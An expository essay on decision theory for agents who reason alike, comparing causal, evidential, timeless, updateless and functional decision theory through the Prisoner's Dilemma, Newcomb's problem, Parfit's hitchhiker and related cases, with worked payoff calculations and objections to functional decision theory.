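# Decision theories for agents who reason alike: cooperation in one-shot games such as arms races

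## The games, the two standard theories, and what "reasoning alike" means

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Game theory deals with cases in which the result also depends on what other agents choose. Both bear on the old question of what a player should do if it has good reason to think that the other player reasons just as it does. On the standard view, this likeness makes no difference. In the best-known test case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself, even though both copies would do better if they cooperated. Defenders of a newer family of theories, the logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), hold that players who reason alike should cooperate, because each of them is settling what their shared reasoning will conclude. If they are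 right, this matters outside puzzles too, because rival states in an arms race may be in much the same position.

### Three games, each played once

A one-shot game is played only once, so the players have no later round in which to reward or punish each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor holds two partners in crime separately and offers each of them leniency for a confession. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) gave the game's payoffs in dollars. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

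| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect alone, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone, 0). Any symmetric two-player game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

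Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it does better whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that to use this argument, each player needs to know only its own payoffs and need not assume that the other is rational. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone. But it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

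Two other games differ from this one only in the order of the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither option dominates. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and the second is worse for each hunter. Reaching the better one takes trust, because with these numbers a hunter should hunt stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

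| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the worst result comes when both drivers go straight. Leaving aside equilibria in which the drivers randomise, there are two, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Drivers who are certain to choose alike therefore cannot reach either one, whereas hunters in the Stag Hunt who are certain to choose alike have an obvious reason to go for the stag. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the contested case, because dominance counts against cooperating even though players who choose alike would prefer that both cooperate.

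### What the one-shot game leaves out

People often cooperate in such dilemmas, and several of the reasons are well understood. When the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can respond to a defection in a later round. John Nash observed in the early 1950s that cooperation can then be an equilibrium, because each player expects a defection to end the other's cooperation for good. Reputation has a similar effect when players change partners but hear how others have behaved. One of the friends to whom Hofstadter sent the game cooperated because he did not want a magazine to list him as a defector.

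A contract that a court will enforce removes the puzzle by changing the payoffs. If every defector must pay a fine of 3, defecting alone brings 2 and mutual defection brings −2, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Concern for the other player has the same effect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) illustrates this with related individuals who share an interest in the total. With the original payoffs, if each player counts both players' winnings as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperation again dominates.

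All of these explain cooperation by replacing the dilemma with an easier game, so theorists exclude them when they want to know whether reasoning alike is by itself a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter forbade his players to contact one another or to count on sharing the money afterwards, and told them to disregard feelings of morality and guilt. The payoffs must include everything a player cares about. If a player would feel bad about defecting and cares about that, its payoff table has different numbers.

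### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. A dominance argument is safe only when the act makes no difference to the circumstances the argument takes as given. But "makes no difference" can mean two things, and the two standard theories disagree about which one matters.

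Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if the agent learned of it. The agent evaluates an act by how probable each outcome is given that it performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the formal difference in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An evidential reasoner conditions on the statement that it performs the act and updates its beliefs about everything else accordingly. A causal reasoner draws a causal diagram, cuts every arrow leading into its own act, sets the act directly, and works out only the downstream effects.

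The two methods usually agree, as they do about the student, but they disagree in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who know they think the same way but have no contact. Let p be the probability that the other twin cooperates. This twin's choice can't affect the other's, so a causal reasoner uses the same p for both options. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger for every p. An evidential reasoner treats this twin's choice as evidence about the other's, so p depends on the option. If the twins are certain to match, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. If they match nine times in ten whichever option this twin takes, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

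Most philosophers who prefer the causal theory are persuaded by cases in which following the evidence looks foolish. Suppose that a hidden condition causes both a disease and a liking for some pleasant, harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. The encyclopedia distinguishes auspicious acts from efficacious ones, and for a causal theorist cooperating with a twin is only auspicious. Soares and Fallenstein reject this verdict for identical players but still call CDT the modern academic standard.

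### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's equivalence

The clash between the theories became famous through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking both yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT favours two-boxing. But agents who take only the opaque box nearly always find a million in it, so EDT favours one-boxing.

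In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. He built a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each of two separated players may take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. A player who takes the thousand alone gets $1,001,000; if both leave it, each gets $1,000,000; if both take it, each gets $1,000; and a player who leaves it alone gets nothing. These payoffs are T, R, P and S, in the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. In both problems, a player can take a thousand dollars and may also receive a million, which the player's own choice cannot influence. The million depends on the other player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma and on a prediction of the player's own choice in Newcomb's problem.

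Lewis removed this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that could justify one. The prime example is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's situation and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a person in such a situation is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. Each prisoner's choice therefore serves as the prediction in the other's Newcomb problem.

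The two theories can disagree even when the replica is very poor. Suppose a player thinks the other will match its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes. Evidential decision theory then values leaving the thousand at q × $1,000,000 and taking it at $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000, so leaving it is better when q exceeds 0.5005. Below that figure, both theories favour taking the money. The threshold is low because a thousand is small compared with a million, and it rises as the gain from taking the money grows relative to the value of the other's cooperation.

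Lewis himself would take the thousand, and so defect, however alike the players were, because his choice has no effect on whether he gets the million. But he argued that anyone who takes one box because one-boxers usually get rich has the same reason to cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and that a two-boxer's reason for taking both boxes is also a reason to defect. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, dispute that the two problems are equivalent. If they are, Newcomb's problem is not an outlandish special case, since, as Lewis remarked, Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

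### The symmetry argument and superrationality

One argument for cooperation does not start from either theory. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport put it forward in 1966, without pressing it hard, and Howard later stated it in full. It assumes, as game theory usually does, that both players are completely rational, that each knows this of the other, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. Row can then reason that Column is very like him and in the same situation, so Column will decide whatever he decides, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. If Row defects, both get the punishment, and if he cooperates, both get the reward, so he should cooperate.

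Hofstadter named the idea and defended it with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different counties who both divide 507 by 13 correctly will both write 39, though neither influences the other. If she first writes 49 and then corrects herself, she changes her belief about what he wrote without thinking that his paper has changed. Hofstadter thought the dilemma works the same way, even for a player who has the others' sealed answers on the table. If reasoning compels an answer, it compels the same answer in everyone who reasons correctly, so the only candidates are universal cooperation and universal defection, and each player prefers universal cooperation. Randomising does not help, because if two players both cooperate with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which is greatest when p is 1.

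For this, it is not quite enough that each player is rational. Each must also rely on the others to be rational and to rely on one another in turn. Hofstadter called such reasoners superrational, meaning that they take into account that they belong to a group of superrational reasoners. This reliance is fragile, because players who reason alike can infer each other's doubts as well. Hofstadter described a game, due to his friend Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can press a button for a sure $100, or refrain and receive $1,000 provided that nobody presses. A player who wavers slightly may infer that the other nineteen are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. If each of the nineteen independently has a 12 per cent chance of pressing, the expected payoff from refraining is less than $100.

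An orthodox game theorist can accept much of the symmetry argument, agreeing that two rational players in a symmetric dilemma will make the same choice, because both will defect. The standard analysis reaches this conclusion by comparing each player's options while holding the other player's choice fixed. Rapoport, Howard's Row and Hofstadter instead assume from the start that the choices will match, and compare only the outcomes in which they do. Whether a player is entitled to do that is still in dispute.

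### Four things that "alike" can mean

The arguments so far have used twins, students, replicas and fellow prisoners almost interchangeably, though these are alike in different ways. Exact copies are the strictest case. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents in identical positions, where it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. Their positions must be identical too, because a perfect copy that receives different information may well act differently.

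Players can also run the same decision procedure on the same inputs without otherwise being copies. Lewis allowed that a replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Howard imagined two computer programs that differ everywhere except in the subroutine they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a shared procedure guarantees matching acts only if it is deterministic. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* says that two copies of a language model with the same weights (the numbers set in training) and the same prompt have effectively the same probability of cooperating. If that probability is one half and each copy draws its answer independently, they will match only half the time.

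One agent can predict another without reasoning like it or being predicted in return. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a dilemma with its own programmers, who need not think like the agent but know how it works, and can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) treats each player's ability to predict the other as a stronger assumption than the similar cognitive aptitudes on which Hofstadter relied. Prediction gives a player a reason to cooperate only if the predictor's own act depends on the prediction, so cooperating gains nothing against a predictor who always defects, even an infallible one.

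The weakest relation is a statistical tendency to choose alike. Two counties may repeatedly vote the same way because similar pressures act on their voters, and two players may match nine times in ten for reasons that have little to do with how either reasons about the game. Lewis noted that partners can be alike in their irrationality as well as in their rationality. The source of the match does not matter to an evidential reasoner, because the match affects the calculation only through the conditional probabilities. A causal reasoner who cannot influence the other player reaches the same verdict however alike the two are. In functional decision theory, likeness counts only where the two acts, or the act and the prediction of it, depend on the output of the same computation.

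## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory choose

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives likeness this narrow role because of how it describes a choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. An FDT reasoner looks for the output of its function that has the best results, including everything else that depends on that output, such as the act of a twin who computes the same function. FDT is the newest of the logical decision theories but also the most explicit, so explaining it first makes its forerunners, timeless and updateless decision theory, easier to follow.

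### The three rules side by side

Evidential, causal and functional theorists all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares write in a form that suits all of them:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an act, x is everything the agent has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of outcome o, a number for how much the agent wants it. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about in an imagined case where the agent, having observed x, does a. The dispute is entirely about how to build this imagined case, which the hooked arrow represents. The three theories build it as follows.

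- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a).
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a)).
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given what follows the bar. OBS is what the agent observes, and ACT is what it physically does. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The arrows represent only causation for a causal reasoner, but they also represent logical and mathematical dependence for an FDT reasoner. The operator do(…), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the causal reasoner sets a variable directly and traces only what lies downstream. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the FDT procedure given beliefs P, graph G and observations x.

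An evidential reasoner conditions on its act, a causal reasoner intervenes on its act, and an FDT reasoner intervenes on the output of its decision function. The FDT rule refers to itself, since the procedure manipulates a variable that stands for its own result. This is harmless because a program can contain a full description of itself and can reason about a variable without knowing its value. The rules also treat the observation x differently. In EDT and CDT, x appears after the bar as an established fact, while in FDT it appears only as an input to the function. This makes no difference against a twin, but it matters a great deal in some other cases.

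An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why conditioning and intervening can give different answers. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that it picked up the $1 bill, we should suspect that it had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if it were to take the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, it would be poorer. An evidential reasoner relies on the first kind of inference. Suppose it believes that it nearly always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has scrambled its brain, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. It will then take the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that it needs the check-up.

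### The twin calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares's Twin Prisoner's Dilemma uses the payoffs that Lewis took from Newcomb's problem. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. Let p again be a causal reasoner's probability that the other twin cooperates.

| Theory | What varies with the imagined choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
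|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Whatever is correlated with the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | Only the effects of the act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | Whatever depends on the function's output | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, as in the earlier dilemma, causal reasoners both defect and leave with $1,000, and evidential reasoners both cooperate. However, an EDT agent that is already certain it will defect cannot condition on cooperating, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. The FDT reasoner sets the function's output to "cooperate" and works out both players' acts from it, then does the same for "defect". It holds fixed everything that does not depend on the output, such as the payoffs.

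Defection still dominates cooperation if we compare the two acts while holding the twin's act fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead assume that both acts still depend on the one function, switching its output from "cooperate" to "defect" leaves each twin worse off, so cooperation dominates. If each theory has its own notion of dominance, a causal theorist cannot appeal to dominance as neutral ground, but that alone does not show that FDT's comparison is the one a rational player should make.

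### Calculators and lesions

The twins' acts are linked by subjunctive dependence, which means that both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and both add 6288 to 1048, both will display 7336, even if their designs differ. Someone who sees one display can be nearly sure of the other, although no signal passes between them. Calculators at opposite ends of the universe, built by species that had discovered arithmetic independently, would also agree, so the agreement does not depend on the shared history of calculators on Earth.

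An ordinary causal link is a special case of this dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator displays, her note also depends on the sum, and would have been different if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

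A predictor's forecast can depend on an agent's decision function even if the predictor is not the agent's twin. The predictor may use a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as long as its forecast tracks what the function returns. Occasional errors weaken the dependence but do not remove it. A good record is not enough to establish the dependence. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The forecast for a blue-eyed FDT agent then does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so the agent takes both boxes.

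The standard case for separating FDT from EDT is the smoking lesion, which adds numbers to the case of a hidden condition that causes both a harmless habit and a disease. Here an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99 times in 100, also gives them a fatal cancer, which people without the lesion get only once in 100. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, an EDT agent values smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, so it abstains. It treats Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent reliable predictor the same way, valuing two boxes at $11,000 and one box at $990,000. A CDT agent also treats the two problems alike, because in both it adds $1,000 to a prospect that it cannot influence.

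An FDT reasoner takes one box and smokes, because the forecast depends on the output of its decision function and the cancer does not. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) had already offered a test for this difference that a causal reasoner can accept, which is whether the agent would gain by binding itself in advance. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking problem, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. A promise to take one box, made before the predictor has examined the agent, causes the predictor to fill the box, whereas a promise to give up gum does not change the agent's genes. A causal reasoner would therefore welcome the first promise and see no point in the second, even though CDT recommends the dominant act in both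 problems once it is too late to promise.

However, the smoking lesion is a poor test, and Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon it. It requires an agent who does not know its own tastes. An agent who felt the craving would already have its evidence about the lesion and would learn nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Also, if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them would not exist.

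Levinstein and Soares prefer a blackmail case in which EDT goes wrong even when the agent has self-knowledge. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. When the letter arrives, an evidential reasoner pays, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites. But termites are equally likely whether she is disposed to pay or to refuse. If she is disposed to pay, she gets letters only when her house is sound and loses $1,000 each time, whereas if she is disposed to refuse, she gets them only when it is infested and loses nothing by refusing. She therefore refuses under both CDT and FDT.

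### What timeless and updateless decision theory contribute

In timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky adds nodes to Pearl's causal diagrams for abstract computations whose results the agent may not know. He represents the agent's decision as the output of such a computation. When two calculators are given the same sum, and we know how each was built and which buttons were pressed, an ordinary causal diagram treats their displays as independent. Yet anyone who has not done the sum should still expect the displays to agree, and a shared node for the sum accounts for this. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 post, Yudkowsky summarized the rule as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

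Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Hofstadter's players infer that their choices will match from the premise that they are all rational. TDT improves on this by giving an agent reason to expect a match only if the timeless diagram contains a shared computation that produces it. But TDT still selects one act at a time, based on what the agent has learned so far.

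Updateless decision theory (UDT) gave that up. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output Y. If S returns Y rather than Z, any other program that calls S with input X will also receive Y, as will a program that calls a different routine that always gives the same answers as S. The choice also changes the behaviour of a routine that returns only the first digit of S's answer, or one that agrees with S only on certain inputs. Dai then treats the physical world as a program that runs S inside it or, since the agent does not know which world it inhabits, as a list of candidate programs. The agent has preferences over the ways these programs might run. For each possible Y, it estimates how probable each run would be if S returned Y on input X, and it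 returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

The agent never revises its probabilities in light of X. Dai uses a problem called counterfactual mugging as an example. An agent starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result keeps its money, because paying would now only lose it $100. Dai's agent compares the two possible outputs for the input "heads", paying and refusing, across both ways the coin could have landed. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth half of $0 plus half of $10,100, or $5,050, and refusing is worth $100 in either case, so it pays. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai's post appeared, describes CDT and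 EDT as dynamically inconsistent here, because an agent following either would agree to pay if asked before the toss but refuse after it.

Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence. It does so when the best policy, meaning the best rule assigning an act to every observation, makes its acts depend on what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability that the next is red. The best policy is to report the share of red among the balls that remain, which is what ordinary Bayesian updating would give.

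In Dai's original version the agent looked for the best output for the input it had actually received. A later revision makes it choose the entire policy first, because outputs chosen one by one can go wrong when numbered copies need to act differently. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as a formula. For each input–output mapping f, the agent computes

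EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible world histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent takes that history to be if it implements f. Let f* be the mapping with the highest total. On receiving X, the agent returns f*(X). It can do all the calculation before it has seen anything.

FDT combines TDT's graph with UDT's treatment of observations. Under the rule given above, the agent chooses only its output for the observation at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and they believe the two versions differ only in some multi-agent problems.

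### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the effect of this treatment of observations in a more familiar setting. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the traveller means what she says. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

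If she reaches the city, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. CDT and EDT both tell her to refuse, because she has already been rescued and neither her act nor the news of it can change that. But a traveller who can foresee that she will refuse cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver detects the lie 99 times in 100 and leaves her, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

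An FDT reasoner standing in front of the cash machine compares two outputs for the input "I am in the city". If the output is "pay", the driver believes her 99 times in 100 and she loses $1,000; the other time, the driver wrongly doubts her and she loses $1,000,000. The expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. If the output is "refuse", the expected loss is $990,000. She pays because the expected loss is smaller. She knows she is in the city, but she does not treat that as fixed when she imagines refusing, because whether she got there depended on the output she is now considering. With these stakes, and if the driver is equally likely to misjudge honest and dishonest travellers, paying is the better policy whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

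The same reasoning gives a more contentious result when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. When both boxes are full, a causal reasoner compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An evidential reasoner takes only one box in the original problem, but here it also takes both, because it can see the million and its choice gives no further evidence about whether the million is there. An FDT reasoner leaves the thousand. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent takes the thousand whenever the second box is empty, leaving the thousand when both boxes are full has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

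The wording "on seeing both boxes full" is necessary. If the predictor had to forecast simply what the agent will do, an agent could falsify every forecast by taking one box if and only if the million was missing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore require a prediction to depend on the agent's decision rule, or policy, and not on the decision itself.

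Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, since in each a prediction of whether the agent will give up $1,000 determines whether it gains $1,000,000. They suspect that the desert story draws our attention to dying and betraying a rescuer, while the box story draws it to the visible money. They also observe that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, and it is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free information. None of this answers someone who would take both boxes and also refuse to pay the driver. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as rational, even though those who do so end up poorer.

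### Two ingredients, and which of them matters for twins

FDT thus differs from CDT in counting logical as well as causal dependence and in not conditioning on observations. MacDermott and colleagues treat these differences separately. In their graphs, each variable is paired with a node for the mechanism that governs it, and the node paired with a decision represents the decision rule. They distinguish six theories by whether the theory conditions, intervenes in a physical causal model or intervenes in a logical one, and by whether it chooses an act given the observations ("updateful") or a decision rule without conditioning on them ("updateless").

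| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the agent's decision rule existed before the forecast and the predictor could study it, which makes the forecast a physical effect of the rule. It recommends defecting against a twin because neither twin's rule is an effect of the other's. In the set-up used by MacDermott and colleagues, both rules are compiled from the same source code. If an agent imagines a physical change to its own compiled rule, its twin's rule stays the same, and the agent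 still does better by defecting. To reach cooperation, the agent has to imagine the code compiling differently everywhere, which is an intervention on a logical variable.

Updateful FDT does the opposite, cooperating with the twin and taking both transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier theory of this kind, though TDT, which intervenes on a computation but takes its observations as given, seems to come close. In the twin's game the players observe nothing before they choose, so refusing to update makes no difference. The same is true of a twin version of any game in which each player makes a single unconditional choice.

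Arguments for cooperating with a twin therefore need to support the logical ingredient, or else EDT. Persuading someone that agents should stick to the policies they would have committed to is not enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe one exception. A causal reasoner who is about to be copied, and can rewrite its own program first, will rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance and the copies can rewrite themselves only later, each will leave its program alone. The exception does not apply to rivals who were never a single agent, because they had no chance to rewrite a shared program before being copied.

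Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in every column of the table, and it also rejects the termite blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also needs only correlations, which an agent can learn by watching similar agents.

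### What would follow if the function returned something else?

FDT needs more than correlations, and this leaves a serious gap in the theory. If a function returns "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate defecting, the agent must therefore ask what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, or in this setting logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted theory of how to reason about these. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent is given a correct graph G, with the logical arrows already drawn. They describe discovering those arrows as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

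In principle, an experimenter can test causal arrows by finding agents similar to the decision-maker, assigning them acts at random and recording how they fare. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole decision rules at random instead. But, as MacDermott and colleagues note, no one can say what experiment would show how the world would look if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere it exists.

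Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a different function. The predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses. To keep forecasts consistent with acts, the agent must imagine that all predictors of its actual function forecast as though that function behaved like the substitute, which is the original supposition again.

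Two attempts at a formal theory show how hard the problem is. The graphical approach requires the agent to recognise its own algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another programming language. The agent must also trace weaker connections between its algorithm and others. A graph can easily represent an opponent built to copy the agent's act 80 per cent of the time, but Soares and Fallenstein see no general way to handle algorithms that correlate with the agent's but do not refer to it.

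The other approach uses no graph. The agent takes a program describing the world and goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that if its algorithm returned a certain policy, that outcome would result. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. This method can go wrong because a false premise implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" yields 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Since the program provably does not return "medium", one can prove that if it did, the payoff would be 3, and the search may then pick "medium" as the best policy. This error cannot occur when the agent searches for proofs about its own output, because a proof that it would not choose some policy would make it choose that policy. However, the search requires knowing which proofs exist, which no computer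 can decide in general, and nobody has satisfactorily extended the method to worlds that involve chance. Dai's version of UDT does not solve the problem either, because it relies on a "mathematical intuition" to work out the consequences of each policy and does not specify how that intuition works.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be impossible, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a forecast of its act would change. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may already be almost certain what it will do and must still evaluate the alternative.

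This matters less for exact twins than for players who merely resemble each other. Any acceptable account of logical counterfactuals would make two runs of one function change together, so the arrows in the twins' graph are not in doubt, and the calculation for the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma needs nothing more. For players who are only similar, Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT also needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and no such theory exists. FDT has no method for drawing the graph for two rival governments.

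## Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

Causal and functional theorists both expect exact twins to make the same choice, but they disagree about whether this gives either twin a reason to cooperate. Few academic philosophers accept FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of those who reject it, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the dilemma, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Arguments 1 to 3 below are for confessing, and 4 and 5 are for staying silent.

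### 1. Confessing is better whatever the clone does

Whatever her clone does, Twinky serves less time by confessing: five years instead of ten if the clone confesses, and none instead of one if the clone stays silent. Functional decision theorists reply that this comparison changes one run of a function while leaving the other run of the same function unchanged. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) holds that a player who imagines cooperating while its twin defects is not imagining a genuine possibility.

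That reply is incomplete, because a deterministic agent always has to consider acts that it will not perform. Soares makes this point in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2017. He thinks the question is which impossibilities an agent should imagine, and that CDT picks the wrong ones when others can predict the agent accurately.

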